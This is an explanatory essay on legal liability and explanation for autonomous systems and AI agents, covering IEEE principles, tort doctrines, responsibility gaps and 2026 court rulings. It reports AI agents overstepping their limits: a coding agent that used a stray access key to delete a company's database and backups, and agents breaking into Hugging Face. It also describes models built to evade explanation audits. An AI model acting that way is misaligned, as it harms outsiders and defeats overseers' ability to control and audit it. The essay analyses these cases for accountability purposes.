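# Accountability and Explanation of Autonomous Systems for Legal Liability and Public Trust

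## What does it mean to hold an autonomous system accountable?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless cars, delivery robots and software agents. In a software agent, a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, decides which tools to use and acts on the results. Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. This duty is hard to apply to an autonomous system. A bus driver who hits a cyclist can tell a court what he saw and why he braked late. If a driverless bus brakes late and hits a cyclist, the braking was controlled by software that one company wrote and another put on the road, and no employee of either chose to brake late. A court still has to decide who pays, and passengers will want to know whether they should keep riding driverless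 buses.

### What the engineers asked for

In December 2016 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, released a set of ethical principles, its Global Initiative's *Ethically Aligned Design*, for public comment. Principle 2, on responsibility, asks manufacturers for "programmatic-level accountability", meaning proof of why a system "operates in certain ways". The proof is intended to settle legal questions of culpability (the degree of fault behind an act, from accident through negligence to intent) and to avoid confusion or fear among the public. The document is a discussion draft by more than one hundred contributors and states that it is not an IEEE standard, so manufacturers were not obliged to follow it.

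The drafters did not define "programmatic-level". It most naturally means that the manufacturer has to show what in the program produced the behaviour, and that assurances of good practice are not enough. But "operates in certain ways" is loose enough that a manufacturer could meet the requirement with a proof about how the car behaves in general, while a person injured by the car wants to know about one particular decision. Principle 3, on transparency, is closer to what the injured person wants, because a system counts as transparent under it if people can find out how and why the system reached a given decision. Principle 1 adds that when a system causes harm, it must always be possible to find the root cause.

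Four recommendations follow from the responsibility principle. Legislatures and courts should clarify responsibility, culpability, liability and accountability, where possible during development and deployment, so that manufacturers and users know their rights and obligations. Designers should consider the different cultural norms of the groups that use their systems. Where the technology is too new for norms to exist, civil society, law enforcement, insurers, manufacturers, engineers and lawyers should develop them together. Finally, producers and users should set up registers of each system's main parameters, of which the committee named nine.

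| Item in the register | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Intended use | What the system is for |
| Training data, if any | The examples from which it learned |
| Sensors and real-world data sources | What it can perceive |
| Algorithms | The procedures it follows |
| Process graphs | Diagrams of how its steps connect |
| Model features, at various levels | The properties of the input on which it relies |
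| User interfaces | How people give it instructions and see its output |
| Actuators and outputs | What it can move, change or send |
| Optimization goal, loss function or reward function | The score that training pushed it to improve |

All nine describe the system as built, so a court with the full register would know what the car could sense but not what it sensed just before the crash.

For that kind of detail the committee looked to transparency, and it held that different people need different amounts of it:

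- Users need a simple way to understand what the system is doing and why, which builds their trust.
- Bodies that validate and certify systems need to see its processes in order to scrutinise them.
- Accident investigators need to understand the internal process that led to the accident.
- Judges, juries, lawyers and expert witnesses need it to inform evidence and decisions at trial.
- Wider society needs a certain level of it to gain confidence in disruptive technologies such as driverless cars.

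The drafters suggested giving people with a care robot at home a "why-did-you-do-that" button, and giving certifiers the algorithms and the record of their verification. For investigators, they suggested storing sensor data securely, as an aircraft's flight recorder does. They offered no such example for the courtroom or the general public, the two settings Principle 2 is about. They also assumed that understanding a system makes people trust it, which needs to be tested by experiment.

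The First Edition of the IEEE Global Initiative's *Ethically Aligned Design*, published in 2019, made the requirement stricter. It dropped the phrase about programmatic-level accountability, and its executive summary required systems to provide "an unambiguous rationale for all decisions made". (The heading of the principle itself leaves out "all".) It also called for a way to divide culpability among designers, manufacturers and operators (the parties that put a system to use). The register also gained a legal purpose, since anyone should always be able to find out who is legally responsible for a given system.

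An unambiguous rationale for every action is a lot to ask of a machine that makes many small decisions every second, and the drafters partly recognized this. In discussing transparency, they conceded that a non-deterministic task, in which the same input may give different results, may defy simple explanation. On competence, they warned that machine-learning systems might not leave a clear record of the steps that led to their current state. An unambiguous rationale may also be false. A program could attach a clear sentence to every action and meet the wording of the requirement without revealing anything about what produced the action.

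Ten years later, legislatures and courts have only partly answered the request. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reported in October that the White House prefers to keep AI safe through lawsuits rather than new rules. Experts doubt that existing US law covers agents that go rogue, and members of Congress are drafting bills.

### One who answers and one who judges

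The word "accountability" is used so widely that it needs defining. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations alone, whose author counted 113 distinct conceptions. Many writers on AI start from a narrow definition by Bovens in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on the institutions of the European Union. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a superior. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

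The actor must be obliged to explain its conduct and answer questions about it, because otherwise its explanations are only public relations or one-sided statements. Bovens also required that consequences be possible, even if none are imposed, because that possibility separates being called to account from volunteering information. He chose "consequences" over "sanctions" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, is stricter and holds that there is no accountability without a sanction. He also adds a last step, changing the AI, because he thinks the purpose of accountability is better conduct in future.

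*Accountability in artificial intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, 2023) illustrates the parts of accountability with a bank that uses an AI system to rate loan applicants. The bank is the actor, which answers for the rating even though the software produced it, and the rejected customer is the forum. The conduct at issue is the credit rating, and the complaint is that the data were discriminatory. The customer's means of holding the bank to account is a request for an explanation, and the possible consequence is a revised decision.

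Accountability is easy to confuse with four related ideas, of which transparency is the closest. Bovens treated transparency as a precondition for accountability because a forum needs information, but a company can publish thousands of pages without having to answer questions about them.

Responsibility and accountability do not always go together. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, describes a trauma victim who commits a crime with ill intent. That person is responsible for the crime, but it would be unfair to blame them fully. He also cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who holds that people can be accountable for what their subordinate, pet or technological artefact did without being responsible for it themselves. Her view suits autonomous systems well because it lets an injured person call the maker or operator to account without first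 showing that someone there made the bad decision.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty, and it is one of the consequences that a forum can impose. Porter, Zimmermann and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing two features of accountability for AI technologies*, point out that the duty to explain and the duty to pay often fall on different people. After an accident, for example, an engineer may have to give evidence while only her employer owes damages. They also warn that the industry's efforts to produce explanations can draw attention away from who will face the consequences.

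Explanation therefore belongs to the opening stage of accountability. It describes, in a way a person can follow, how particular inputs led to a particular decision. The IEEE drafters' "why" does not distinguish between several kinds of explanation, which Porter and colleagues separate using the example of a medical system. Saying that the system recommended insulin is a description, saying that the insulin lowered the patient's glucose is a causal explanation, and saying that insulin was right because simpler treatments had failed is a normative one. Technical methods for explaining AI can help with descriptions and can approximate causes, but they cannot show on their own that a decision was justified. Porter and colleagues assign that task to the people who developed the system or chose to use it.

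### Can the machine itself answer?

Porter and colleagues hold that machines cannot give explanations, and that "accountable AI" is shorthand for techniques people use to explain what machines did. Cranefield and Oren instead ask what a software agent would need to take part in accountability by giving accounts, demanding them from others and improving as a result. They observe that most research treats software as an object of accountability, something for people to track and constrain. The process they propose has three phases: the account-giver supplies information, the two sides debate it, and the account-taker reaches a judgement and perhaps orders a remedy.

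They illustrate this with a fictional earthquake. A robot brings supplies hours late, and the condition of the wounded worsens. The human operator asks why it avoided the direct route, and learns that a rescue robot on a more urgent task was blocking the way. An obstacle missing from the map then delayed the supply robot, so the operator asks why it had not requested a new aerial survey. The robot answers that its rule allows a request only for missions above priority 5 and only if the map is at least a day old. The map was two hours old. The operator lowers the minimum map age to one hour for every robot and has the mapping drones skip maintenance so they can fly more often. Days later several drones fail, and the operator's supervisor finds that the operator never consulted a maintenance technician.

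The robot in this story gives a useful explanation because it cites the rule behind its action, and the operator can change that rule. This works because the robot has explicit rules to cite, which a network trained on millions of examples generally does not. Cranefield and Oren list among the open problems what an agent should record, how much of that record counts as an account, and how to stop an agent from excusing every failure as bad luck.

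Consequences are harder to apply to a machine. Cranefield and Oren expect a rational agent to put more effort into goals for which it could face sanctions. According to Lechterman, the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders hold that an AI system lacks the mental states needed for responsibility, but that people can still sanction it by modifying or deleting it. Modifying the system may well prevent a second accident, but the machine can't pay the hospital bill from the first because it owns nothing.

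A legislature could in principle let machines own property by making them legal persons, as companies are. In an abstract printed in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank warns that because AI entities cost almost nothing to create, owners could split their business among many of them, each with too little money to pay for the harm it does. Jason Allen and Florian Gamper reject legal personality for AI outright, arguing in the abstract printed in Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026) that liability must ultimately attach to natural or legal persons, meaning people or bodies such as companies.

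Recent law also treats an AI system as a source of evidence and a thing to repair, and holds its developer or operator accountable. Since January 2026, California Civil Code section 1714.46 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise other defences, including evidence about causation and about what they could have foreseen. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a June 2026 German ruling that made Google liable for its AI search summaries. The court treated the summaries as an expression of the company's own business and rejected the argument that users can check the answers for themselves.

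### The legal terms

Suppose that a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian, who sues. Details differ between countries, but a few ideas recur almost everywhere.

Negligence is causing harm through lack of reasonable care. California's general rule, as the California Legislature (2025) summarised it while debating the new section, makes people responsible for their wilful acts and for injuries that come from a "want of ordinary care or skill". The pedestrian typically has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that its conduct fell below what a reasonable person or company would have done, and that this failure caused her injury. Courts usually start on causation with the but-for test, under which the failure caused the injury if the injury would not have happened without it. The negligent act here is a human one, such as releasing software that had failed its braking tests or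 sending the robot into a crowd it was not designed to handle.

A product defect claim focuses on the product rather than the company's conduct. A robot may be defective because it left the factory with a loose sensor, contrary to its design, because the design makes every unit unsafe, or because the manufacturer failed to warn of a danger. With a program that learns, it is hard to tell a defect from an unlucky decision, since even a well-designed system will sometimes err.

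Strict liability is liability without fault. An employer commonly pays for wrongs that employees commit at work, however carefully it chose and supervised them. Many legal systems also hold manufacturers strictly liable for at least some defects, although the injured person must still prove the defect and that it caused the harm. Porter and colleagues note that defendants in strict liability cases need not justify their conduct, and that one purpose of such rules is to make sure victims receive compensation.

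Intent is the most serious level of fault. A person intends a result when they act to bring it about, and many courts treat a person who acts knowing the result is nearly certain in the same way. Intent matters most in criminal law, but it can also raise the damages in a civil case. A robot's programmed goal is not intent in this sense, so a prosecutor would look for the intent of whoever set the goal or gave the instruction.

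The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence leaves a question open. In civil cases the person who sues normally bears it. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, she must show that her version is more likely than not. Criminal prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Legislatures and courts can ease the burden through a presumption, which treats a fact as true unless the other side disproves it. The burden of proof may decide the pedestrian's case, because she has to prove what went wrong inside a program she has never seen and the defendant controls.

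The law's main remedy for that imbalance is disclosure of evidence before trial, which American lawyers call discovery. In common-law countries, each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents and data, including material that hurts the other side's own case. Courts in much of continental Europe have traditionally ordered far less disclosure. Even under a broad order, the company can hand over only what it has kept. If the robot saved no sensor data from the minute before the collision, the pedestrian's lawyers will have to argue from the design documents and test results.

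## When does the law need to know why a machine acted?

Most decisions never need explaining in court. An American jury does not have to say why it disbelieved a witness, although a judge who passes a criminal sentence must give reasons. Before 1969, American couples could divorce only by proving that one of them had done wrong, for example by deserting the other, but now every state lets them divorce without giving a reason. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz et al., 2017) uses such examples to work out what explanations US law demands of people and whether it could demand the same of AI. The working group behind the paper, made up of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists and convened by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, found that the law varies a great deal in when it requires an explanation, but much less in what the explanation has to contain.

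### When someone owes an explanation

Explanations take time. A doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes, but would also see fewer patients. The group therefore looked for the conditions under which people expect an explanation despite the cost, and found three:

- **The decision affected someone else.** An investor who loses her own money owes nobody an account of her strategy, but one who loses a client's money may well owe the client one.
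- **Knowing about a mistake would be useful.** Usually this means that a court could award compensation, or that the decision-maker could do better next time.
- **There is some reason to suspect a mistake.** The grounds may be bad inputs (a lender never checked the credit report), a baffling result (a driverless car veers off an empty road) or a temptation to cheat (directors could enrich themselves at the shareholders' expense).

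All three are matters of degree. The more serious the injury, the weaker the suspicion that can justify demanding an explanation. US civil procedure works in roughly the same way. A claimant must show an injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy, and must produce some evidence of wrongdoing before the defendant has to answer it.

That last requirement is a problem when the evidence is in the defendant's logs. A car that leaves an empty road is suspicious even without them, but a bus that brakes one second late in ordinary traffic may look like bad luck.

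### What the explanation has to contain

Suppose a driverless bus comes round a bend at dusk, and a cyclist is standing in its lane 20 metres ahead, waiting to turn. The sensors detect her at once. But she has a large white box on her carrier, and for one second the software labels it as blowing litter, which the bus does not brake for. By the time the bus brakes, it cannot avoid her.

According to Doshi-Velez and colleagues, an explanation should answer at least one of these questions:

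- What were the main factors in the decision? Perhaps the box counted for more than the outline of the rider.
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision? The bus might have braked at once for a smaller box, or at noon.
- Why did two similar cases end differently, or two different cases end alike? The same bus may have stopped for another cyclist at the same bend that morning.

A system's decision can be explained without tracing signals through its software, just as a human driver can testify without anyone tracing their neurons. The group argued that two technical properties are enough. The first is local explanation, which means accounting for a particular decision instead of the system's behaviour in general. Engineers can get it by varying the inputs and seeing which changes affect the result most. The second is counterfactual faithfulness, which means that the explanation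 still holds when the facts change a little. If a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because of her income, she can expect to get the loan once her income rises.

Suppose a system *f* receives inputs *x* and makes the decision *f(x)*. A separate explanation program produces a rule *e* that a person can read, such as "do not brake for pale, boxy objects near the ground". The rule is locally faithful if *e(x′) = f(x′)* for every *x′* that is identical to *x* or only slightly different. Anyone who can run both the system and the rule can count how often they agree, so a regulator could require faithful explanations in a set share of cases or only in certain settings. The test uses only inputs and outputs, and the group saw this as a way for companies to explain decisions without revealing trade secrets.

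The developer has to prepare for this by choosing in advance the human terms the system's explanations will use, such as "cyclist" and "litter", and training the system to connect its sensor readings to them. It also has to store the data from each decision so that someone can reconstruct it later. Lawsuits are hard to prepare for because lawyers often learn which terms matter only after the accident. If the training data never distinguished loaded bicycles from other bicycles, an expert cannot simply query the system about loaded bicycles. The group suggested training a substitute measure afterwards or having the parties agree on one. It also noted that courts can already draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep information.

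### Has the human standard held up?

The group recommended that, for the time being, AI systems should have to explain a decision wherever the law would require a person to. A lower standard would let companies use their software to avoid accountability. A higher one would burden harmless products, such as a smart toaster that had to explain how it determined that the bread was ready. Neither people nor machines are clearly better at explaining their decisions. People can explain a decision afterwards without having planned to, but their accounts are often inaccurate and change under social pressure. A machine can reproduce its steps exactly, but only if someone designed it to save them.

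One European judgment supports the idea that courts can work with this kind of explanation. In February 2025, in a case about an Austrian credit score (C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible account of how a company actually used their data. It added that telling them how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, in wording very close to the group's second question.

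Other work has weakened the claim that outsiders can check a system while its contents stay secret. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Dylan Slack and colleagues (2020) attacked two popular explanation methods that feed a program many altered inputs. They built programs that used race to judge real people but switched to a rule that ignored race whenever the input looked artificial. The explanations mostly reflected the second rule. A company could hide discrimination in the same way, so a court may need access to the program itself.

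Software agents are a further difficulty. The 2017 paper mostly deals with systems that turn a set of inputs into one decision, like a loan model. An agent may take hundreds of steps, and each depends on text the model wrote earlier and on files or websites that may since have changed. It is also unclear what counts as a slight change to a page of instructions. The claim that machines can meet the human standard has therefore held up best for systems with few inputs. For agents, it depends heavily on how much of the run the operator saved.

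### One crash under four kinds of liability

What the cyclist has to prove determines whether she needs to know why the bus waited. Suppose one company developed the bus and its software, and a local bus company operates it and has let the brakes wear down.

A vehicle travelling at speed *v* and slowing at a steady rate *a* stops in a distance of *v²/(2a)*. The bus was moving at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), so it covered 10 of the 20 metres while the software waited. Brakes in good order would have slowed it by 6 metres per second every second, but the worn ones slowed it by only 4.

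| Software | Brakes | Road left when braking starts | Road needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits one second | Worn | 10 m | 12.5 m | Hits her at about 16 km/h |
| Waits one second | Good | 10 m | 8.3 m | Stops 1.7 m short |
| Brakes at once | Worn | 20 m | 12.5 m | Stops 7.5 m short |
| Brakes at once | Good | 20 m | 8.3 m | Stops 11.7 m short |

Either repair alone would have saved her, so the delay and the worn brakes are both but-for causes.

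To prove negligence, the cyclist has to show that people at the developer were careless, and knowing why the bus acted helps her identify which people and which act to examine. If the software mistook the box for litter because the training data contained few loaded bicycles, she will argue that a reasonable developer would have collected more examples. If engineers added the one-second wait to stop the bus braking for plastic bags, she will ask how they tested it around cyclists. The reason matters to breach (the failure to take reasonable care) and to the causal link between that failure and the crash. It matters less to foreseeability, because courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, so the developer can't escape liability by pointing out that nobody had thought of white boxes.

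American courts sometimes weigh a precaution with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Omitting a precaution is negligent if its burden *B* is less than the probability of the harm *P* times the size of the loss *L*. If tests with loaded bicycles would have cost $200,000 and removed a one-in-ten chance of a $5 million injury over the life of the fleet, the expected loss was $500,000 and skipping the tests was negligent. If the chance had been one in a hundred, the expected loss would have been $50,000 and skipping them would have been reasonable. A court can't apply the formula until someone knows why the bus waited, because the reason determines which precaution to evaluate.

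A claimant can sometimes prove carelessness without knowing why a machine acted. Under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a court may infer carelessness from an accident that does not normally happen without it, if the defendant was in control. This would work well for a bus that drove onto an empty pavement, but it works badly against the developer here because another company maintained the brakes. Her claim against that company is easier, since she can prove carelessness from the maintenance records and hardly needs to know why the software acted as it did.

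In design defect cases, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The cyclist's expert then has to identify the feature that caused the wait and propose a better alternative, such as software that slows down first and classifies the object afterwards. The reason for the bus's behavior therefore matters to proving the defect as well as causation. It can also change the type of claim. If a misaligned camera on this one bus produced the wrong label, the bus has a manufacturing defect and the design may be fine. Some courts instead ask whether the product was less safe than ordinary consumers expect. Under that test, the cyclist may need to show little more than that the bus failed to stop for a person in plain view.

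A strict liability statute might make the operator pay for any injury its driverless buses cause. The cyclist would then have to prove only that the bus hit her and what her injuries cost. Why the software waited and how careful anyone was would be irrelevant to her claim.

An intentional wrong requires intent by a person, so the reason the bus acted as it did is only evidence of what somebody at one of the companies meant or knew. A record showing that the software classified her as litter would be evidence against intent. If the record instead showed that the software had identified a cyclist, and that a setting kept the bus moving to stay on schedule, investigators would want to know who chose the setting.

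A large bus operator can be nearly certain that one of its vehicles will eventually injure somebody, but American tort law does not generally treat this as intent. The American Law Institute's Restatement, a summary of the law that judges often follow, suggests that near-certain knowledge should count as intent only when the harm is to a particular victim or a small group in one place. Without that limit, every railway would be an intentional wrongdoer. Consciously ignoring a serious risk is recklessness, which can still support some criminal charges and extra damages.

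### Does strict liability make explanation unnecessary?

Under strict liability, a company has to pay however careful it was, so the cyclist can ignore how the developer arrived at its design, though she may still have to prove what the design did. Doshi-Velez and colleagues write that the defendant's explanation is irrelevant under strict liability, which comes close to saying that there is little point in finding out why the machine acted. Their example, however, concerns a manufacturer's decision to adopt a poor design, not why a machine acted.

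Under product liability law, she must prove the defect. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which counts software as a product, keeps that rule. Causation can still be disputed even under the imaginary statute that makes the operator pay for everything. If the bus had stopped in time and a lorry had then pushed it into her, the operator would deny that its bus caused the injury, and the bus's records would show whether it did.

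How fault is shared can depend on why the machine acted. Suppose the cyclist had no rear light. If the bus located her by laser and then misread the shape of her box, a light would have made no difference, and she should receive full damages. If the software relied on a camera that needed contrast, a light might have made the bus brake sooner, and a court could reduce her award. Juries do divide fault in such cases. In 2025, a Miami jury assigned a third of the blame for a fatal Autopilot crash to Tesla and the rest to the driver.

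Once the bus operator has paid, it will want to recover some of the money from the developer. A court cannot work out each company's share from the stopping distances, because neither cause was enough on its own. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays people injured by a vehicle that was driving itself, can pay less if the injured person was partly at fault, and can then claim against anyone else responsible.

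Strict liability can spare the cyclist much of the work of explaining what went wrong by moving it into a later dispute between companies. This helps her, since the companies have the records and the experts. But the companies can settle privately, and then neither she nor the passengers may ever learn the cause.

### The responsibility gap and the nearest human

Some philosophers think learning machines leave nobody to blame. Andreas Matthias made the best-known case for this in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that control requires knowing enough about what will happen. A machine that keeps learning while in use comes to follow rules nobody wrote, and its maker cannot predict, even in principle, what it will do. He concluded that it would be unjust to hold the maker or the operator responsible for its behaviour, and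 that the machine cannot bear responsibility either. In his view, society must then either give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

Matthias's argument is weak where it moves from "could not predict this act" to "had no control". Someone who lets an unpredictable dog loose in a playground cannot say which child it will bite, but has still chosen to take the risk. The argument is also less suited to the many AI systems that stop learning before release, because a company can test the version it sells, though never in every situation. It is most convincing when even the general kind of harm comes as a surprise.

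Other philosophers have answered him differently. Sven Nyholm (2018), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, treats a self-driving car as one partner in a collaboration that people start, supervise and can stop, and looks for responsibility among those people. Daniel Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that the gap exists, because holding someone responsible can mean several things, including asking for reasons and demanding better conduct. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and the active duty to prevent harm. A compensation fund would do little to close any of these. John Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, expected people to still want someone to punish after the victim had been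 paid, and thought they might pick a scapegoat.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that in highly automated systems, that scapegoat tends to be the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, when the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to handle a confusing emergency by hand. Case studies cannot show how common the pattern is, but experiments by Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) found a similar tendency. When a human driver and an automated car shared control and both made mistakes, participants blamed the human more.

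After the fatal crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber. They said she had been watching a television show on her phone, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. No court decided whether Uber shared the criminal blame.

Explanations can protect the person nearest the machine from unfair blame. If the bus had carried an attendant with a stop button, passengers might well have blamed her for not pressing it. But the log would have recorded only one second between the sensors detecting the cyclist and the bus braking, less time than most people need to notice a hazard and react.

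### The defence that the agent acted alone

Companies have tried to use the responsibility gap as a legal defence. In an early example, Air Canada refused a passenger a discount that its chatbot had promised. As Schneier recounts, the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal sided with the passenger. Schneier wants courts to treat AI agents as the legal agents of whoever deploys them.

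By 2026 the success of the defence depended largely on whether the other side had to prove a state of mind. No such proof was required in the German case about Google's AI summaries, which the Munich regional court decided on 28 May (LG München I (2026)). Two related publishing companies had found that Google's search box suggested a search for their name together with the German word for "scam". The summary for that search began with "Yes" and linked them to dubious firms with which they had no connection. None of the web pages that Google listed made that link.

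The court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed statements. Under German law, a claim for such an order does not depend on fault. The court held Google responsible for the summaries because it had introduced the AI and only it could influence the algorithms. The court rejected the argument that users could check the answers. It also worried that the publishers would otherwise have no remedy, since they could not sue the linked websites for something those sites had never written.

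The judges did not need to know why the model had confused the companies. They compared its text with the linked pages and saw that the claim did not appear there. The reason for the error could matter if the publishers sought damages, for which German law generally requires intent or negligence.

Not all other German courts have followed the Munich ruling. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) lists rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that also hold companies answerable for AI output, at least in principle, and sees the courts converging. But on 1 June a Berlin court refused to treat AI summaries as the search company's own commercial communication, because it thought users understand them as digests of other people's websites (Grünecker, *AI Search Engines Before German Courts*, 2026). The Berlin claims concerned trademarks and unfair competition, so the Berlin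 and Munich decisions can both stand for now. Google told Xpert.Digital (2026) that it intends to appeal against the Munich ruling, and the Hamm case may go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

In the United States, the dispute concerns a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At a Reuters event on 25 September, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, rejected talk of rogue agents. He compared them to ordinary tools, saying that if somebody tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). He added that "audit trails tell the real story". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, he meant that when companies had claimed a system escaped their control,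 the records later showed it had followed instructions.

Ferguson's remarks indicate how he would enforce the law, but they do not bind courts. They are also narrower than they sound. Brinsa recalls that in 2024 Ferguson opposed the FTC's case against Rytr, an AI writing tool that could generate fake reviews, because he thought a provider should be liable only if it knew or had reason to know that a customer would break the law. Still, unlike a prosecutor, the FTC can act against an unfair practice without proving intent. The practice must cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits must not outweigh the harm.

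An agent's instructions are also harder to define than the comparison with a tool suggests. Brinsa describes a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, that hit a login problem in April 2026 and tried to fix it on its own. It found an access key in an unrelated file and deleted the company's main database and backups in about nine seconds. The agent broke explicit safety rules, so it did not simply follow instructions. But it used only access that people had left within its reach, and the cloud platform did not require confirmation. A court could find those arrangements careless without deciding whether the agent "went rogue".

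Criminal law gives the defence much more room to argue. Sokhansanj (2026) observes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human who intended the break-in. Under the main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorised. Johnson (2026) writes in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack anyone. Leonard Bailey, who once led a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not look to the current statute.

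Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the reports on the incident would read like a confession if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". Replacing the agent with an employee supplies the criminal intent that is missing. An American company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits for it at work, but somebody must have had that intent.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson also interviewed, thinks that after a second or third hack, a company can no longer say it did not know what its agents could do. This is a strong argument for negligence or recklessness but a weaker one for hacking charges, because a company can know that its agents sometimes break into computers without knowing that a particular agent is breaking into a particular computer now.

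Civil claims may face a similar obstacle. The advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in September under California's computer-access law (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The group is seeking a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems, but no money. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". California bars defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, which may remove one of OpenAI's defences, but the computer-access law covers people who act "knowingly", and the group must still prove that OpenAI did so. A claim about poor safeguards, like the one California brought in November, avoids this problem.

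### When careful companies still cause harm

In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that AI agents will harm outsiders. Under Learned Hand's formula, a company that has taken every precaution worth its cost is not negligent, so anyone its agents still injure bears the loss.

The economist Steven Shavell set out the main argument for strict liability in such cases in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). A careful company that doesn't have to pay for accidents that happen despite its care has no reason to consider them when deciding how much of the activity to do. If it must pay for them all, it may run fewer agents or keep them away from tasks where the expected damage exceeds the benefit.

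American law holds people strictly liable for harm caused by abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Under the Restatement, the activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), argues for applying this category to the training and deployment of advanced AI. Ordinary coding agents fit it poorly because they are in common use and the harm they cause is mostly data damage and financial loss. An experiment in which powerful agents practise hacking fits better, but it may not cause physical harm either.

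Defenders of negligence rules can reply that reasonable care includes not only the quality of the software but also decisions about whether to release an agent, what access to give it and when to require a person's approval. PocketOS could probably have avoided its loss by keeping the key away from the agent, however the model behaved. A company that uses an agent may be able to avoid much of the risk that looks unavoidable to the developer, and it would have less reason to take care if the developer had to pay for everything. This argument is persuasive for everyday business use but weaker for outsiders such as Hugging Face, which had no say over OpenAI's precautions.

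Anthropic, another leading AI developer, has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question, according to Kovacs's *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the September hearing, favours a simple rule: "if you break it, you pay for it." Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that he is preparing a bill to make technology companies liable for attacks by their agents. Even under that rule, a victim would have to prove that an agent caused the damage and whose agent it was.

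## Can rules of careful conduct be built into the program?

A court investigates a crash after the harm is done, and the records it needs may not exist. Developers can help by building a program so that some facts about its conduct are provable from the start. The IEEE drafters asked for proof in 2016, and this approach comes closer to it than any later explanation. A developer might prove that the program followed a rule fixed beforehand, that the rule itself prevents certain accidents, or that a supervising program blocks dangerous actions, but each proof depends on assumptions that can fail on the road.

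### Proving that the program followed its rule

A tax office has good reason to keep its rule for choosing which returns to audit secret, because cheats who knew the rule would adjust their returns. But a taxpayer who cannot see the rule cannot tell whether she was selected by the rule or by an official. Publishing the source code would not settle this, since the code alone does not show that the office ran it on her return. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way for the office to prove that it applied the rule to her return without revealing the rule.

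The method starts with a cryptographic commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. The office takes a secret random key *k* and the file *m* that contains its rule, computes *c = H(k, m)*, and publishes *c*. *H* is a hash function, which scrambles a file of any size into a short string. Nobody can work out the rule from *c*, and the office cannot feasibly find another rule and key that produce the same string. Once the office reveals *m* and *k*, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the rule has not changed.

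The office would then proceed as follows:

1. Before any returns arrive, it publishes a commitment *A* to its software. This stops it from picking a victim first and writing a rule to fit.
2. For each return, it publishes a commitment *B* to the taxpayer's data and a commitment *C* to the decision.
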